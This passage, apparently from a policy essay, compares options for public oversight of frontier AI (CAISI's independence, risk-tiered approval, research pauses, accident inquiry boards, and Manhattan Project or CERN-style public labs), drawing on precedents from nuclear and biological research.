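Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre had lost two directors since April, one within days of being hired, and the head of NIST was filling in. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

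Some of the secrecy has an innocent explanation, since detailed results on hacking could help attackers. That justifies withholding the details, but not concealing whether a model did well or badly. The federal agency that crash-tests cars publishes the results, as ABC News points out, and also sets safety standards.

Another part of the Commerce Department could easily take over CAISI's job of arguing with foreign governments about regulation. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's early years suggest that splitting CAISI's jobs would change little on its own. The centre would also need a director with a fixed term, a duty to publish at least a summary of each test, and enough technical staff to contradict a company.

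The National Security Agency has a different overlap of roles, because it helps write the hacking standard that its director applies under the June order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but the ones it names already work under contract to the Pentagon, a large buyer of AI, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

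In July the administration was considering a new independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Finra is a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could have the power to punish companies, which CAISI lacks. But if AI companies paid for it and supplied its experts, it would have the same weakness as the collider reviews.

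### Approval that rises with risk

NIH matched containment to the estimated danger of an experiment, and the White House does something similar for launches of nuclear material. The June order on AI has a single threshold, for hacking ability, and outsiders can't check whether it is sensible. The test behind it is classified, and the White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August without making it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

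A public funder could sort projects by computing power and by what the system is allowed to do unsupervised. A student's image classifier would need no extra approval. An AI that runs laboratory robots for days would need outside tests, and a training run near the European threshold would need approval from the head of the agency. These criteria are crude, but they don't require anyone to invent a probability of losing control. Officials would have to lower the computing threshold regularly, because better methods let developers build more capable systems with the same computing power.

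Few public projects would reach the top tier. The method would be more useful for private training runs, but to apply it to them a government would need a law and the right to inspect data centres.

### Funding pauses

American agencies can suspend AI grants, but they have no standing rule for pausing a dangerous kind of AI research, as NIH did with altered viruses in 2014. Such a rule would be easy to write, but it would stop university groups while companies carried on, and some of the work it stopped would be safety research. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect companies to underfund safety research, as does CSIS. They also note that some safety work requires advanced capabilities or helps to create them, so a pause on capability research could cover it by accident, as the 2014 pause covered research on treatments for MERS.

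A voluntary pause that covered companies would need the kind of agreement that biologists had in 1974. Vermeer attributes their success partly to a small community with shared norms and a common view of the risks, which AI researchers lack. Biologists later failed to reach a similar agreement on gene editing. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, despite Chinese rules and earlier calls for a moratorium. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. When scientists then called for a global halt, many of their leading colleagues disagreed.

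A government could more usefully pause work on machines it owns. If a model on a public supercomputer behaved dangerously, the laboratory could stop similar runs there until someone explained the behaviour, without cutting off grants to study the problem.

### Independent accident inquiry

Accident investigation may apply best to AI, because investigators don't have to predict anything. It can also cover private companies, as American investigators already examine crashes of privately owned airliners. AI has only parts of such a system. The companies investigate themselves, an outside evaluator sometimes publishes its own report, and the president's task force plans an early-warning channel, but none of these is an independent board that can demand records and publish its findings.

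Congress could create one and give it access to logs, staff and models. For public research, agencies could begin sooner by requiring grant recipients and contractors to preserve logs. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ortega suggests deciding in advance which events developers must report. That would help with near misses, which companies have little reason to publicise.

People investigating an AI accident would have an advantage over those who examined Challenger's wreckage, because they could run a saved model through the same situation hundreds of times. But an inquiry works only if the first serious accident leaves people able to hold one. Inquiries would therefore do more to prevent a second cyberattack on hospitals than to prevent a permanent loss of control.

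### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Most of these safeguards fail because the leading work is private, which raises the question of whether the state should take it over. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to recommending this. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission described such intelligence as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

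*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* reported that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. The recommendation sets no safety tests or conditions for stopping. It also would not necessarily put the state in control, since companies could keep the expertise and much of the equipment while the government paid them to go faster.

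The Manhattan Project is also a poor precedent for a lasting lead in AI. Some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer thinks a monopoly on the most advanced AI might be just as unrealistic.

### A CERN for AI

European politicians prefer to compare their plans to CERN. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued that Europe could not get trustworthy AI by relying on foreign companies or on regulation alone. The think tank's later design, *Building CERN for AI*, borrows from ARPA, the American defence agency now called DARPA, and calls safety, transparency and democratic accountability "paramount".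 That is much more than the American commission offered, but a think tank's proposal is not binding.

The EU has so far set up something smaller, called RAISE. It links existing research centres across Europe, and its core is €107 million of grant calls, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. That is about 0.1% of the budget of the EU's main research programme. The money helps scientists use AI in fields such as materials and climate, and one official said the aim was to outpace the United States and China.

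In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Holger Hoos and a colleague, Morten Irgens, argue instead for a single large site. They want it to have CERN's independence and stability, but their main argument is that Europe should regain control of its technology. France, Germany and the European Commission also planned a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative for early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* urged them to include appropriate security measures, which are worthwhile for protecting a model from theft but don't make it controllable.

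### Would public control make caution easier?

A government that owned the leading project could stop it without a new law or a company's consent. It would face no pressure from customers or shareholders, and it could pay for safety research that no firm would profit from. These are advantages, but the older programmes show that officials who can stop a project often don't. The AEC controlled the fuel, the research and the licences, and still withheld its estimate of a worst-case accident for eight years. Soviet state ownership didn't prevent the accidents at Mayak and Chernobyl.

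An AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably make secrecy worse. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a history that Hatz summarises, argue that secrecy badly damages decisions inside an organisation and trust between countries. Secrecy may also fail to protect information. Ord's study of the same period, also in Hatz's review, describes how Soviet spies got into the wartime project. Ord concludes that an AI project with equally good security would have rivals close behind it, leaving little time at the end to work on safety. Developers would therefore have to do that work from the start.

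A project like CERN would be easier to trust, because CERN publishes its research and does no military work. For AI, publishing everything would give anyone access to dangerous models. A public laboratory could publish its test results and safety methods but withhold the models. Even then, the overlap that Blomquist and colleagues describe would be a problem, because some safety methods would help rivals build more capable systems. CERN's openness also did not make the safety review of its collider independent.

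A secret project could still have inspectors with security clearances who report to legislators rather than to its director. The Atomic Energy Commission tried to hide failed emergency cooling tests from the congressional committee that oversaw it, so inspectors of an AI project would need their own access to the machines.
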